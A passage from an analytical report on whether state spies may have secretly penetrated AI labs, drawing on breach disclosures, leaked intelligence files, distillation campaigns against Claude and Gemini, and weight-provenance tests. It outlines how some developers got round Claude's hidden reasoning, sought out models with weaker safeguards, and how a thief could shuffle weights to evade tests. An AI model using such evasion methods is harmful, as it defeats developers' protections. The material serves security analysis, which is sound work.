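A victim that has never been publicly named may still have disclosed its breach. It may have told its customers, its regulator or the police, or published a statement like Alcoa's that was too vague for anyone to connect to the campaign. If 20 of the 141 victims in Mandiant's report had announced a breach at the time without mentioning a Chinese group, the true share that disclosed would be 14 per cent, but an outsider comparing the report with old newspapers would still find no match.

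Counts of victims also include failed attacks. Google wrote in January 2010 that other companies had been "targeted" and in March that they had been "victims", and any of the other four companies that came forward may have lost less than Google did. The Senate committee's wider total of about 50 events includes cases in which the FBI had warned a company without confirming that the hackers had got in. In the SolarWinds campaign, thousands of customers installed the tampered update, but the hackers used it against only a small fraction of them. If a third of Aurora's 34 companies had kept the hackers out and said nothing, while all five that spoke had suffered real breaches, the share of victims that spoke would rise from 15 to about 22 per cent.

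The choice of campaigns has the opposite effect, raising the share of victims that disclosed. Aurora and SolarWinds became public because Google and FireEye, respectively, disclosed their own breaches. If Google had kept quiet, there might have been no list of 34 companies to study. The table can't include a campaign if every victim stays silent and no investigator finds its servers. Excluding Google from the Aurora count corrects for part of this bias and lowers the share to four in 33, or 12 per cent.

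Most of these cases are more than ten years old. Listed American companies had only general guidance on reporting cyberattacks until the SEC's 2023 rule, so Alcoa's silence in 2008 is weak evidence of what a listed company would do now.

### Disclosure since 2023

Listed companies do seem to disclose intrusions more often than they used to. Microsoft announced the Russian intrusion into its email a week after detecting it, and F5 disclosed the theft of its source code as soon as its permitted delay ended. HPE shows the change most clearly. During Cloud Hopper, its lawyers told staff not to share "any information" about one investigation outside the project, but in January 2024 it told investors that the Russian group that had broken into Microsoft had also been in HPE's email.

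Outside that group, the pattern looks much as it did in 2013. Google did not name the hospitals and research institutions that UNC6508 had spied on, and most of the dozens of organisations affected by BRICKSTORM are also unnamed. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that suspected Chinese state hackers had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into several. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* gives the victims' sectors but not their names. The announcement came from Anthropic rather than the victims, just as Mandiant and McAfee had disclosed attacks on unnamed organisations more than a decade earlier.

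The recent cases are too few, and too many of their victims are unnamed, to calculate a new share. The improvement also depends mostly on a rule that covers only material breaches at listed companies. For a private lab that loses only research, the older campaigns are probably the better guide.

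## What leaked and declassified files show about secret penetrations

Investigators can list only the break-ins they have found, but the intelligence agencies behind them keep fuller records. Outsiders occasionally get to read these records. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists many secret documents, including some about operations by the NSA's British counterpart, GCHQ. Other records have come from a leak at a Chinese hacking company, a CIA history that reporters obtained, and telegrams that Soviet spies sent in the 1940s.

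### Technology companies

In early 2009 the NSA began an operation called Shotgiant against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. By 2010 the agency had broken into servers at the company's Shenzhen headquarters. IEEE Spectrum's *U.S. Suspicions of China's Huawei Based Partly on NSA's Own Spy Tricks* reports that the NSA could read employees' email, including founder Ren Zhengfei's, and stole the source code of some products. It also obtained information on 1,400 customers, according to ITPro's *NSA hacked into Huawei servers, according to reports*.

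The NSA wanted to find out whether Huawei had links to the Chinese army (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2014) and to spy on people who used Huawei's equipment. "Many of our targets communicate over Huawei-produced products," according to an NSA document quoted in Sanger and Perlroth (2014), *N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat*. With the source code, the agency could look for flaws that would let it into networks built from those products anywhere in the world.

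The New York Times and the German magazine Der Spiegel revealed the operation against Huawei in March 2014, five years after it began. They learned of it from Snowden's documents, not from Huawei. A Huawei official then objected to the spying, according to Newser's *Snowden Docs* (2014).

Shotgiant is probably the leaked case most like what an AI lab has to fear from a state. An intelligence agency got into a leading technology company, read its founder's email and took source code, and the public didn't hear about it for years.

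In a joint project called MUSCULAR, the NSA and GCHQ copied data from the fibre-optic cables that connected Google's and Yahoo's data centres, so they didn't have to enter either company's computers. This gave them access to hundreds of millions of accounts, many of them Americans', according to a Washington Post report reprinted in The Tico Times as *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013). A secret tally from January 2013 counted more than 181 million records in 30 days, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NSA Intercepts Links to Google, Yahoo Data Centers*. The records included text, audio and video, as well as details of who had emailed whom.

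Google had caught Chinese hackers in its corporate network in 2009. But a company's login records and security alerts are unlikely to show that someone is copying signals from a cable between two of its sites. Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, said the company had "long been concerned about the possibility" of such snooping, and it had been encrypting more of its services. But his outraged reply suggests that Google didn't know anyone was actually doing it. GCHQ declined to comment, and the NSA disputed the story's account of how much data on Americans it collected this way.

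GCHQ also got into Belgacom, Belgium's largest telephone company, whose customers included the European Commission and the European Parliament. The journalist Ryan Gallagher (2014) found in *Operation Socialist* that GCHQ attacked in stages during 2010 and 2011 and eventually reached the core of the company's networks. It could then tap communications that Belgacom carried for other people.

Belgacom's staff first noticed a problem in the summer of 2012, when emails stopped arriving. They did not find the cause, highly sophisticated malware disguised as Microsoft software, until June 2013 (Gallagher, 2015). They seem to have found it because of the email fault rather than a security alarm. If the malware had not disrupted email, it might have gone undetected for much longer.

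The Belgacom attack was already in the news in September 2013 when Der Spiegel used Snowden's documents to identify GCHQ as the attacker. Belgian prosecutors later found that the malware had communicated with three internet addresses belonging to a British company, according to Security Affairs' *The Belgacom hack was the work of the UK GCHQ intelligence agency*. Britain's Home Office refused to cooperate with their investigation. The addresses alone would have pointed to Britain but not necessarily to GCHQ, because many kinds of attacker can rent a server there.

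The last of these companies, Gemalto, made SIM cards, the chips that identify a mobile phone to its network. Each card holds an encryption key, and anyone with a copy of the key can listen to that phone's calls. In a 2010 slide, GCHQ reported that there was malware on several of Gemalto's machines and that it believed it had access to the company's entire network, according to Softpedia's *Gemalto Finds No Evidence of NSA, GCHQ Stealing SIM Keys*. The news site The Intercept published the documents on 19 February 2015.

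Gemalto replied within a week. It had detected two sophisticated intrusions in 2010 and 2011, and now concluded that an NSA and GCHQ operation "probably happened". But it said the attackers had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen large numbers of keys there. According to The Next Web (2015), the agencies had tried to intercept keys on their way from suppliers to phone companies, and Gemalto had never sold SIM cards to four of the 12 phone companies that the documents list. One of the four, a Somali company, had reportedly lost 300,000 keys.

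Windows Central's *Gemalto denies 'massive theft' of SIM card encryption keys* reports that several security researchers thought Gemalto had dramatically underplayed the attack. They had a point, since Gemalto took only six days to produce a reassuring account of events that were four or five years old. But the GCHQ slide isn't neutral evidence either, because the people who wrote it had reason to impress their superiors, and "believed" is weaker than "confirmed". Gemalto's objection about the four phone companies also suggests that some of the keys came from other suppliers. The safest reading is that GCHQ got into part of Gemalto's network, and outsiders don't know how far it got.

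Gemalto had known since 2010 and 2011 that skilled attackers had broken in, but apparently did not know who they were. An AI lab today could similarly have closed its investigation of an intrusion by unknown attackers, and learn years later from a newspaper that an intelligence agency was responsible.

### How many operations the agencies ran

*U.S. spy agencies mounted 231 offensive cyber-operations in 2011, documents show* (Gellman and Nakashima, 2013) describes the scale of American hacking, using a classified intelligence budget from Snowden's documents. The 231 includes only operations meant to manipulate, disrupt or destroy data or machines, which is how US agencies define "offensive". It excludes spying, which they call "exploitation", so it is not the number of times the United States broke into foreign computers that year.

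The figures for spying are much larger. Under GENIE, a $652 million project, the NSA placed hidden programs called implants on foreign computers, routers and firewalls.

| Year | Machines with implants |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 21,252 |
| 2011 | 68,975 |
| End of 2013 (planned) | At least 85,000 |

The budget counts machines and doesn't give the number of companies affected. One organisation may have had hundreds of implants, and one compromised router can give access to thousands of other devices.

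In 2011 GENIE's staff of 1,870 made full use of only 8,448 implants, about one in eight of the total. Most of the others were kept for later use. An intelligence official compared this kind of access to prying open a window and leaving it unlocked to come back through later. An implant that sits idle for a year sends out little traffic for a security team to notice, and the victim has not yet lost anything. A staff shortage limited how many implants the NSA could fully use, and the agency had built an automated system, TURBINE, to manage "potentially millions" of them.

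According to the budget, NSA operators also altered victims' system logs to hide intrusions, and NSA engineers designed implants to survive software and equipment upgrades.

The Obama administration declined to acknowledge any of these operations. The public likewise learned of the NSA's map of Chinese espionage victims only because someone leaked it to a broadcaster.

A less reliable list came from the Shadow Brokers, an unidentified group that had tried to sell NSA hacking tools. On 31 October 2016 it published the addresses of servers that it said the Equation Group had compromised. That is security researchers' name for a hacking team they widely believe to be part of the NSA. SiliconANGLE's *Shadow Brokers releases list of servers hacked by the NSA* (2016) counts 352 internet addresses and 306 domain names, with dates from August 2000 to August 2010. They belonged to some 49 countries,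 including American allies such as Italy and Spain, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Shadow Brokers' new NSA data leak*.

Nextgov's *The Shadow Brokers Post List of Allegedly Hacker Servers* (2016) cautions that nobody had confirmed the link to the NSA or authenticated the list. The hackers may have used some of the servers only to attack others, so the servers' owners weren't necessarily the intended targets. If the list is genuine, any organisation that found itself on it was learning of an intrusion at least six years old.

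The best leaked evidence from the Chinese side concerns i-Soon, a private company that hacks for government clients. On 16 February 2024 an anonymous user posted many of its internal files on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Record reports that two i-Soon employees told the Associated Press that the company and Chinese police were investigating the leak, which is close to an admission that the files were real. An analyst at the security firm SentinelOne concluded from the files that i-Soon had apparently compromised at least 14 governments.

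The leaked i-Soon files don't include the stolen data, but many list the level of access and the kinds of data the company obtained in each intrusion, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024). i-Soon worked closely with China's Ministry of Public Security and the military. Its leaked chats run from November 2018 to January 2023, according to Unit 42 security researchers, so they became public between one and five years after they were sent.

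i-Soon did not always wait for orders. HarfangLab, a French security company, found that contractors of this kind may break into an organisation first and then look for a client who wants the data. This complicates any estimate of how likely a state is to attack an AI lab. No official would need to decide that OpenAI's training methods were worth an operation. A contractor might try because somebody in the government would probably pay for them.

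### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. According to Crypto Museum, the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, became equal owners of the company on 12 June 1970, and the CIA became its sole owner in June 1994. The agencies rigged the machines so that they could easily read customers' messages. The customers included India, Pakistan and Iran, but not the Soviet Union or China.

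The operation became public on 11 February 2020, almost 50 years after the purchase, when The Washington Post (2020) and the German broadcaster ZDF described a classified CIA history they had obtained. In it, the CIA's historians called the operation "the intelligence coup of the century". The company had already gone into liquidation in 2018. A successor firm called the findings "very distressing", according to Swissinfo, and the Swiss authorities opened an inquiry.

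Suspicions had been public for much longer. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto AG employee as a suspected spy and held him for nine months. According to The News International's *Intelligence coup of century*, the company dismissed reports that it was working for Western intelligence as "an unbelievable conspiracy theory". A BBC investigation in 2015 found that the company had worked with American and British intelligence during the Cold War. The public therefore had good grounds for a correct suspicion for 28 years, despite the company's denial.

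The case shows that a customer could have a compromised supplier for decades without any break-in for its security staff to detect. The rigged machines encrypted messages as the customer expected. The case does not show that every suspicion of this kind is right, because people remember the ones that documents later confirmed.

### Venona and the atomic spies

On 1 February 1943 the US Army's codebreakers began a small project, later named Venona, to read Soviet diplomatic telegrams. Their chief suspected that Stalin might be negotiating a separate peace with Germany. The Soviet Union enciphered its telegrams with one-time pads, sheets of random numbers that make a message unbreakable if nobody uses a sheet twice. But the factory that made the pads had duplicated some pages, which made some messages breakable. When the codebreakers began to read the telegrams in 1946, they found that many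 came from spies.

According to *Venona*, a 1999 book by the historians Haynes and Klehr, the messages the codebreakers read refer to 349 citizens, immigrants and permanent residents of the United States who had covert relationships with Soviet intelligence. More than half of them, nearly two hundred people, remained known to American investigators only by cover names. They included a navy captain, a woman in America's wartime intelligence agency and somebody senior enough to meet Roosevelt and Churchill.

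An unidentified share above 50 per cent is striking because the investigators had the spies' own reports and decades to study them, far more than a company has when it finds strange traffic on a server. Some cover names appear only once or twice, though, which makes them hard to identify. The share has fallen since the book came out, as researchers have used Alexander Vassiliev's notes from KGB files to match more cover names to people. The Wilson Center's *Index and Concordance to Alexander Vassiliev's Notebooks and Soviet Cables* (2014) sets out those matches.

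The count of 349 also probably misses many people, because the codebreakers read only a minority of the telegrams. It may include some people who were not spies, since the NSA's *Venona*, a formerly top-secret history, warns that a name in the Soviet messages is not certain proof of spying.

The share of telegrams the codebreakers could read varied widely by year and office. NSA's *Venona Story* (2019) puts the readable share of telegrams from the KGB's New York office to Moscow at 1.8 per cent for 1942, 15 per cent for 1943 and 49 per cent for 1944. For the Washington office in 1945, it was only 1.5 per cent, or 36 messages out of 2,338. Six of those 36 concerned Donald Maclean, a British diplomat in Washington who was spying for the Soviet Union. With slightly worse luck, the codebreakers would have had no readable Washington messages about him.

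The Soviet Union also had spies in the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. Four of the known spies worked at the project's laboratory in Los Alamos. This espionage is the closest historical parallel to a technology race in which one side steals the other's research.

- **Klaus Fuchs**, a physicist, and **David Greenglass**, a machinist. Venona helped investigators identify both, and their cases became public in the early Cold War.
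- **Theodore Hall**, a physicist whom Haynes and Klehr consider far more valuable to the Soviets than Greenglass. Venona exposed him too, but he withstood the FBI's questioning. The government could not use the telegrams in court without revealing that it had read them, so it never prosecuted him.
- **Oscar Seborer**, a soldier with technical training. An informant led the FBI to him in 1955, by which time he had moved to the Soviet Union.

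*Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) points out that the public knew of only Fuchs and Greenglass until the NSA began to release the telegrams in July 1995. Seborer's spying stayed in classified FBI files until Klehr and Haynes found it and named him in 2019, four years after he died in Moscow. His spying went undetected for about ten years, and the government then knew about it for 64 years before the public did.

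Some scholars have called him the most harmful of the four, but Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021) argues from the laboratory's documents that he wasn't. Haynes and Klehr also describe sources on the bomb project, code-named Quantum and Pers, whom Venona's investigators never identified.

By 1955 the US government knew of all four spies, but for the next 40 years the public knew of only two. Disclosure depended mainly on whether the government could prosecute without revealing Venona, and little on how serious each case was. It could prosecute Fuchs's courier network and Greenglass that way, but not Hall. A government that learned from its own spying that somebody had penetrated an AI lab would have a similar reason to keep the breach secret.

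Despite the secrecy around Venona, Soviet intelligence knew more about it for decades than American voters did. William Weisband, a Soviet agent, worked in the codebreakers' Russian section from 1945 to 1950. Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer and Soviet spy, received summaries of the translations while he was posted to Washington. Haynes and Klehr think President Truman probably did not know of the project directly, because the army's chief of staff feared leaks from the White House.

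### How the secrets came out

| Case | Spying began | Public learned | Delay | What revealed it | Who admitted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Early 2009 | March 2014 | 5 years | Snowden's documents | Nobody on the American side |
| Google and Yahoo | By late 2012 | October 2013 | At least 10 months | Snowden's documents | Nobody; the NSA disputed details |
| Belgacom | 2010 | September 2013 | About 3 years | The victim found malware; Snowden's documents identified GCHQ | Not Britain, which refused to help investigators |
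| Gemalto | 2010 | February 2015 | About 5 years | Snowden's documents | The victim, in part |
| Shadow Brokers' servers | 2000 to 2010 | October 2016 | 6 to 16 years | Other hackers | Nobody |
| i-Soon's targets | By 2018 | February 2024 | 1 to 5 years for the chats | An anonymous leak | Two employees, indirectly |
| Crypto AG | 1970 | February 2020 | Nearly 50 years | A leaked CIA history | The CIA, but only in its secret history |
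| Theodore Hall | 1940s | 1995 | About 50 years | Declassified telegrams | The US government, by releasing them |
| Oscar Seborer | 1940s | 2019 | About 75 years | Historians, in FBI files | The laboratory, after the historians |

Belgacom is the only victim in the table that did much to expose its own breach, and even then the public learned who was responsible only through Snowden's leaks. Four of the nine rows depend on those leaks, as does the count of American implants. Without them, people might still regard reports that the NSA had broken into Huawei as speculation.

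Defectors sometimes exposed spies faster. Elizabeth Bentley, an American courier for the KGB, went to the FBI in 1945 and named dozens of people. But she brought no documents, her statement did not lead directly to any espionage prosecutions, and many people didn't believe her. The telegrams later confirmed most of what she had told the FBI, but the public could not see them until about 50 years after her statement.

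The computer break-ins typically became public after a delay of about five years. The delay was closer to 50 years when outsiders had to wait for governments to open their files or for someone to leak an official history. Like average dwell times, both figures are probably too low, because they leave out cases that are still secret.

### Limits of the evidence

Leaks show more successes than failures because intelligence officers write presentations about operations that worked, leakers copy what looks important, and newspapers publish the most surprising parts. Suppose an agency tries to get into 40 companies and succeeds at ten. Its staff write up eight of the successes and three of the failures, and somebody leaks all 11 accounts. A reader would infer a success rate of 73 per cent, when the true rate was 25 per cent.

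This problem affects Venona less. Which telegrams the codebreakers could read depended on which pages of the pads the Soviets had duplicated, not on how well a spy was doing. But Venona doesn't give a success rate either, because nobody has a full list of the people Soviet intelligence tried to recruit.

The targets also differ from today's AI labs. The agencies attacked Belgacom, Gemalto, Google and Yahoo mainly to reach other people's communications. AI labs hold similar material, since people tell chatbots private things, but a state that wants to build better models would want a lab's research. An NSA spokesman told Gellman and Nakashima that the US Defense Department does not engage in economic espionage. If so, most of the leaked files describe an agency that had no interest in the kind of theft that labs worry about most. The i-Soon files come from China, whose hackers do steal commercial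 secrets, according to US officials, but the known victims in the files are mainly governments.

Most of the technical cases are also more than ten years old. Google was already encrypting more of its traffic in 2013, and a tap on its cables would yield less now. Attackers have improved too, and the files don't show whether attackers or defenders have gained more.

These files only partly show how often spies secretly penetrate organisations like the leading labs. Capable agencies have got into major technology companies several times and stayed there for a year or more without public exposure. The files also give some minimum counts of penetrations, such as 68,975 machines in 2011 and at least 14 governments for one mid-sized Chinese contractor. But no leaked or declassified file gives both the number of companies an agency tried to enter and the number it got into. Without both numbers,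 nobody can calculate the chance that an attempt on a lab would succeed, or the share of technology companies that have an intruder now.

None of these files describes a break-in at a leading AI lab. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because most of the files date from before labs had much worth stealing. If a state agency had broken into a lab in 2023 and the break-in stayed secret for as long as Shotgiant did, the public would find out in 2028.

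## Whether a stolen model would leave public traces

In 2024 a security official at a leading AI lab told a colleague there was no reason to worry about Chinese theft, because no model resembling the lab's own work had appeared in China. A lab insider relayed the conversation to Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, who described it to The Washington Times (2024). The story is third-hand, and the lab and the official are unnamed, but the reasoning is plausible enough to test.

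The official assumed that a thief would release something built on the lab's model, and that it would rank high on public leaderboards, which compare models by test scores. Because no Chinese model had scored at the lab's level, the official concluded that nobody in China had the lab's model. Harris and his brother Jeremie were perplexed that labs expected state-backed thieves to flaunt what they had stolen. In the same interview, Edouard Harris went much further and said that American AI work "is just being stolen on a routine basis", but the article cites no case, and the weakness of the official's argument isn't evidence that thefts occurred.

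Some thieves do publicize what they take. The people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu posted them on 4chan, and TeamPCP soon advertised the code it said it had taken from Mistral. The official's test works reasonably well for thieves like these.

The official's standard has also become less reliable. Chinese models now come close to American ones on science and programming tests, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. By that standard, the lab should now be alarmed, yet nobody has confirmed a theft of weights.

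### Why a thief might show nothing

A government that published a stolen model, or sold access to it, would give the owner a chance to recognise it. In one method Banerjee describes, the developer trains the model to react to a secret passphrase, then types the passphrase into any model it suspects is a copy. Being caught would harm the government diplomatically. The victim would also tighten its security, which might prevent the government from stealing the next model.

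The thief could get plenty of use from the model in private. Banerjee suggests it could be used for mass surveillance or weapons development or, if stolen before its release, to speed up domestic AI research. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* predicts that China would use stolen internal models to improve its military and cyber capabilities. Faster research might eventually lead to better Chinese models, but those would have their own weights.

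Stolen algorithmic secrets are even harder to spot, because a lab that uses a stolen training method still trains the model itself. Labs also legitimately copy each other's ideas all the time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* credits OpenAI and Google with the Transformer design used in today's language models and with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Developers everywhere now use both.

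OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. DeepSeek may have worked out the method from public hints, and it may have trained on answers from OpenAI's models, as OpenAI alleged. Nothing suggests that DeepSeek had a stolen OpenAI document, but R1's test scores could have been the same if it had.

CNAS has a similar problem in measuring distillation. Chinese models do relatively well in science and programming and worse on abstract puzzles. That pattern is equally consistent with companies training on American models' answers and with companies spending a limited budget on the skills customers pay for.

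### Why distil a model you have already stolen?

The best evidence against a theft of weights is how hard Chinese companies have worked to get answers from American models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes about 190 million exchanges with Claude to five Chinese developers, compared with 16 million in Anthropic's February post. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini but did not name who was behind it.

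| Developer | Model | Period | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Moonshot | Claude | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Claude | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Not named | Gemini | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 100,000 prompts |
| Xiaomi | Claude | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 exchanges |
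| Alibaba | Claude | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | Claude | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu | Claude | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Claude | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

These are the American companies' own counts. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the US allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere use distillation. But the practice itself is well documented. According to The Straits Times, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other records and found that distillation from American models had spread into mainstream industry.

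The companies' methods are more revealing than the totals. Anthropic hides Claude's full reasoning and sends users a coded reference to it. Moonshot saved those references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the original reasoning. An unnamed lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different trick to extract the reasoning. Neither would have needed to do this with Claude's weights, because it could have run the model itself and read the full reasoning for any question.

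The weights would also have revealed the probability Claude gives to each possible next word. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains that the original form of distillation needs those probabilities and that companies can't get them through the public service.

Moonshot also passed its customers' questions to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from its model Kimi. It did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, had uploaded surveillance data about one person. If the Chinese government had given Moonshot a copy of Claude, it is hard to see why Moonshot would have sent such material to an American company.

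Zhipu first tried to distil the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, but Fable's safeguards hindered this. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. With stolen Opus 4.6 weights, they could have removed the safeguards altogether.

DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly moved on to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when Anthropic strengthened its defences. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that this claim rests largely on anonymous sources. OpenAI itself has described a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked the core of that campaign to people connected with Moonshot. Moonshot has denied building its models through distillation.

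This evidence makes it unlikely that these companies had the weights of the Claude models they were distilling. The main alternative explanation is that they had the weights but too few chips to run the models. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would put Alibaba's 151 million exchanges at 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. At RAND's upper estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, Alibaba could have generated them itself for about $8 million to $19 million. Alibaba could easily pay that, but US export controls limit the chips it can buy, and Lambert thinks it is far easier to get access to a banned model than to smuggle in tens of thousands of chips. Scarce chips could explain why a company with the weights would still use Anthropic's servers for ordinary answers, but not why it would use elaborate tricks to extract hidden reasoning that it could have read from its own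 copy.

### Companies, spies and old models

The campaigns are much weaker evidence about a spy service, which need not share a stolen model with Alibaba or Moonshot. If it did share the model, many engineers could also reveal the theft, and a company might build the weights into a public product that the model's owner could test.

Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that independent Chinese labs distil because they lack data, not as part of a national project. The post also noted that Anthropic hadn't caught any of China's big technology companies doing so, but Anthropic has since named Alibaba as the largest offender. CNAS sees signs of possible coordination because three companies used similar methods. Shared suppliers could explain much of that similarity. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's requests passed through some of the same fraudulent accounts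 as Alibaba's, and SenseTime bought transcripts from resellers. CNAS treats industrial espionage as a separate Chinese effort.

A stolen model also becomes outdated. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, so a company that had stolen an older model would probably still want answers from the newest one. This doesn't explain why Zhipu returned to Opus 4.6, or why Alibaba harvested both Opus 4.6 and its successor. The explanation is stronger for older thefts. A copy of GPT-4 stolen in 2023 would be nearly useless to Alibaba in 2026, so Alibaba would be distilling Claude whether or not somebody in China had that copy.

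The campaigns also provide no evidence about unreleased models. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil its restricted models, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Someone who wanted those models would need a borrowed login or the weights.

### Testing whether one model came from another

If a suspicious model appears, its answers are weak evidence of where it came from. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that two models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and one derived from it. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can also produce a resemblance without any theft of weights.

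In July 2026, US officials accused Moonshot of distillation over its Kimi K3 model, but researchers said there was no evidence for it, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Two months later, Anthropic published counts of Moonshot's requests from its own service records. Such records would not reveal a spy running a private copy of a model, because the spy would send Anthropic no requests.

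Comparing weights works much better. Each layer of a language model contains small units, which can be reordered along with their connections without changing the model's answers. Similar units in two separately trained models are therefore unlikely to be in the same positions, but a copy inherits the original's order and keeps it even after further training. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. With only ten units, a perfect match would happen by chance about once in 3.6 million tries, and real layers have thousands of units.

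Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 openly available models and identified all 69 related pairs. The test linked one model to its original even after further training that amounted to more than a third of the original's total. It also confirmed that the leaked Miqu model was derived from Meta's Llama 2, as Mistral's chief executive had said. A thief could defeat this test by shuffling the model's units, so the researchers built a second test that first realigns them. The second test still worked when they retrained whole layers from scratch, but unlike the first, it doesn't give exact odds.

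Their tests can distinguish stolen weights from copied answers because they count a distilled model as independent of its teacher. The teacher remains a black box to the distiller, as Sokhansanj (2026) puts it in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly each layer changes the signal passing through a model. This method correctly classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models in the test. Three earlier methods that also use internal activity recognised every related pair, but identified only 0, 2.1 and 28.6 per cent of the unrelated pairs as unrelated. A lab that relied on one of those earlier methods could easily accuse an innocent competitor.

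Both approaches require the suspect model's weights or a view of its internal activity. The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues needs only the probability the model assigns to each piece of text, which the owner has to estimate from the model's answers if it isn't available directly. Models predict text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on, so a descendant retains a faint record of the order of its ancestor's training data. The owner, who knows that order, checks whether the suspect model predicts later examples better. In all but six of more than 40 retrained models, the probability of so strong a link between training order and predictability arising by chance was around one in a hundred million or lower.

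A variant of the test needs only a few hundred tokens of text from the suspect model, if the owner retrains the last part of its own model several times on reshuffled data. A state that used a stolen model to write propaganda could therefore leave usable evidence, but the owner would first have to suspect those particular texts. *TokenPrint (2026)* compares which words models are likely to use in response to 250 fixed questions, but does not claim to establish a model's exact origin from its outputs. Researchers ran all these tests on open models, most of them much smaller than the leading ones.

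Even a strong match between two models may not settle whether one was copied from the other. On 4 July 2025, an entity called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen. It reported a correlation of 0.927 between some of the two models' weights, according to Zhang (2025). Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) reports that the lab replied the next day that it had not trained Pangu on top of another company's model. HonestAGI could make the comparison only because both models' weights were public.

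### How much a missing copy counts

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have published the weights of many of their models, so Anthropic and OpenAI could download them and compare them with their own. Both have openly accused Chinese companies of distillation, so they would have good reason to announce a match, but neither has announced one. This is decent evidence that none of those published models began as stolen American weights, although nobody outside the labs knows whether they have run the comparison.

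Finding no matching model in public is very weak evidence that no copy exists on a closed military network. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10 per cent chance that criminals or activists have stolen a leading model, and that nine in ten such thieves would have exposed it by now. Seeing no copy should lower that chance to about 1 per cent. If the suspected thief is instead a spy service with only a one in 20 chance of exposing the model, the chance of theft falls only from 10 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. The results differ mainly because the spy service is much less likely to reveal the model.

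A stolen training method would leave no copied model to find. The official at the unnamed lab was dismissing the threat of Chinese theft of the lab's work in general, including theft by spies and theft of its methods, but the absence of a lookalike model is very weak evidence that no methods were stolen.

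## How likely an unknown compromise is

Some well-known people in AI are sure that foreign spies are already inside the leading labs, while others expect them to get in soon. Neither the labs nor the US government has confirmed such a case. Public evidence can narrow the range of reasonable answers but can't settle the question.

### Claims that spies are already inside

In March 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that the labs had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". He assumed that they were "fully penetrated" and that China was getting "nightly downloads" of all their research and code, but gave no source. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, explains that Andreessen was quarrelling with Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor who had defended the company's decision to publish less of its research. Andreessen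 called for the government to nationalise OpenAI mostly to mock that secrecy, and later clarified that he didn't want it to happen. Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI at the time, replied with the much weaker claim that a state could easily steal the company's secrets.

Andreessen's firm, a16z, returned to the subject in *Ben Horowitz: Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future* (2026), which says keeping secrets was "always a delusion" because Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals. The claim was again part of an argument for open models. The number of Chinese nationals at these companies also doesn't show how many of them, if any, work for Beijing.

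In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI make a more detailed case that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, but for this conclusion they cite only the assessment of an unnamed former defence official with counterintelligence experience. They add that "we should assume" China's government knows every algorithmic secret the American labs know and has passed them to Chinese companies, though they concede in a footnote that they have no specific information about which companies. This assumption may be sensible for planning defences, but it isn't an estimate of what has happened.

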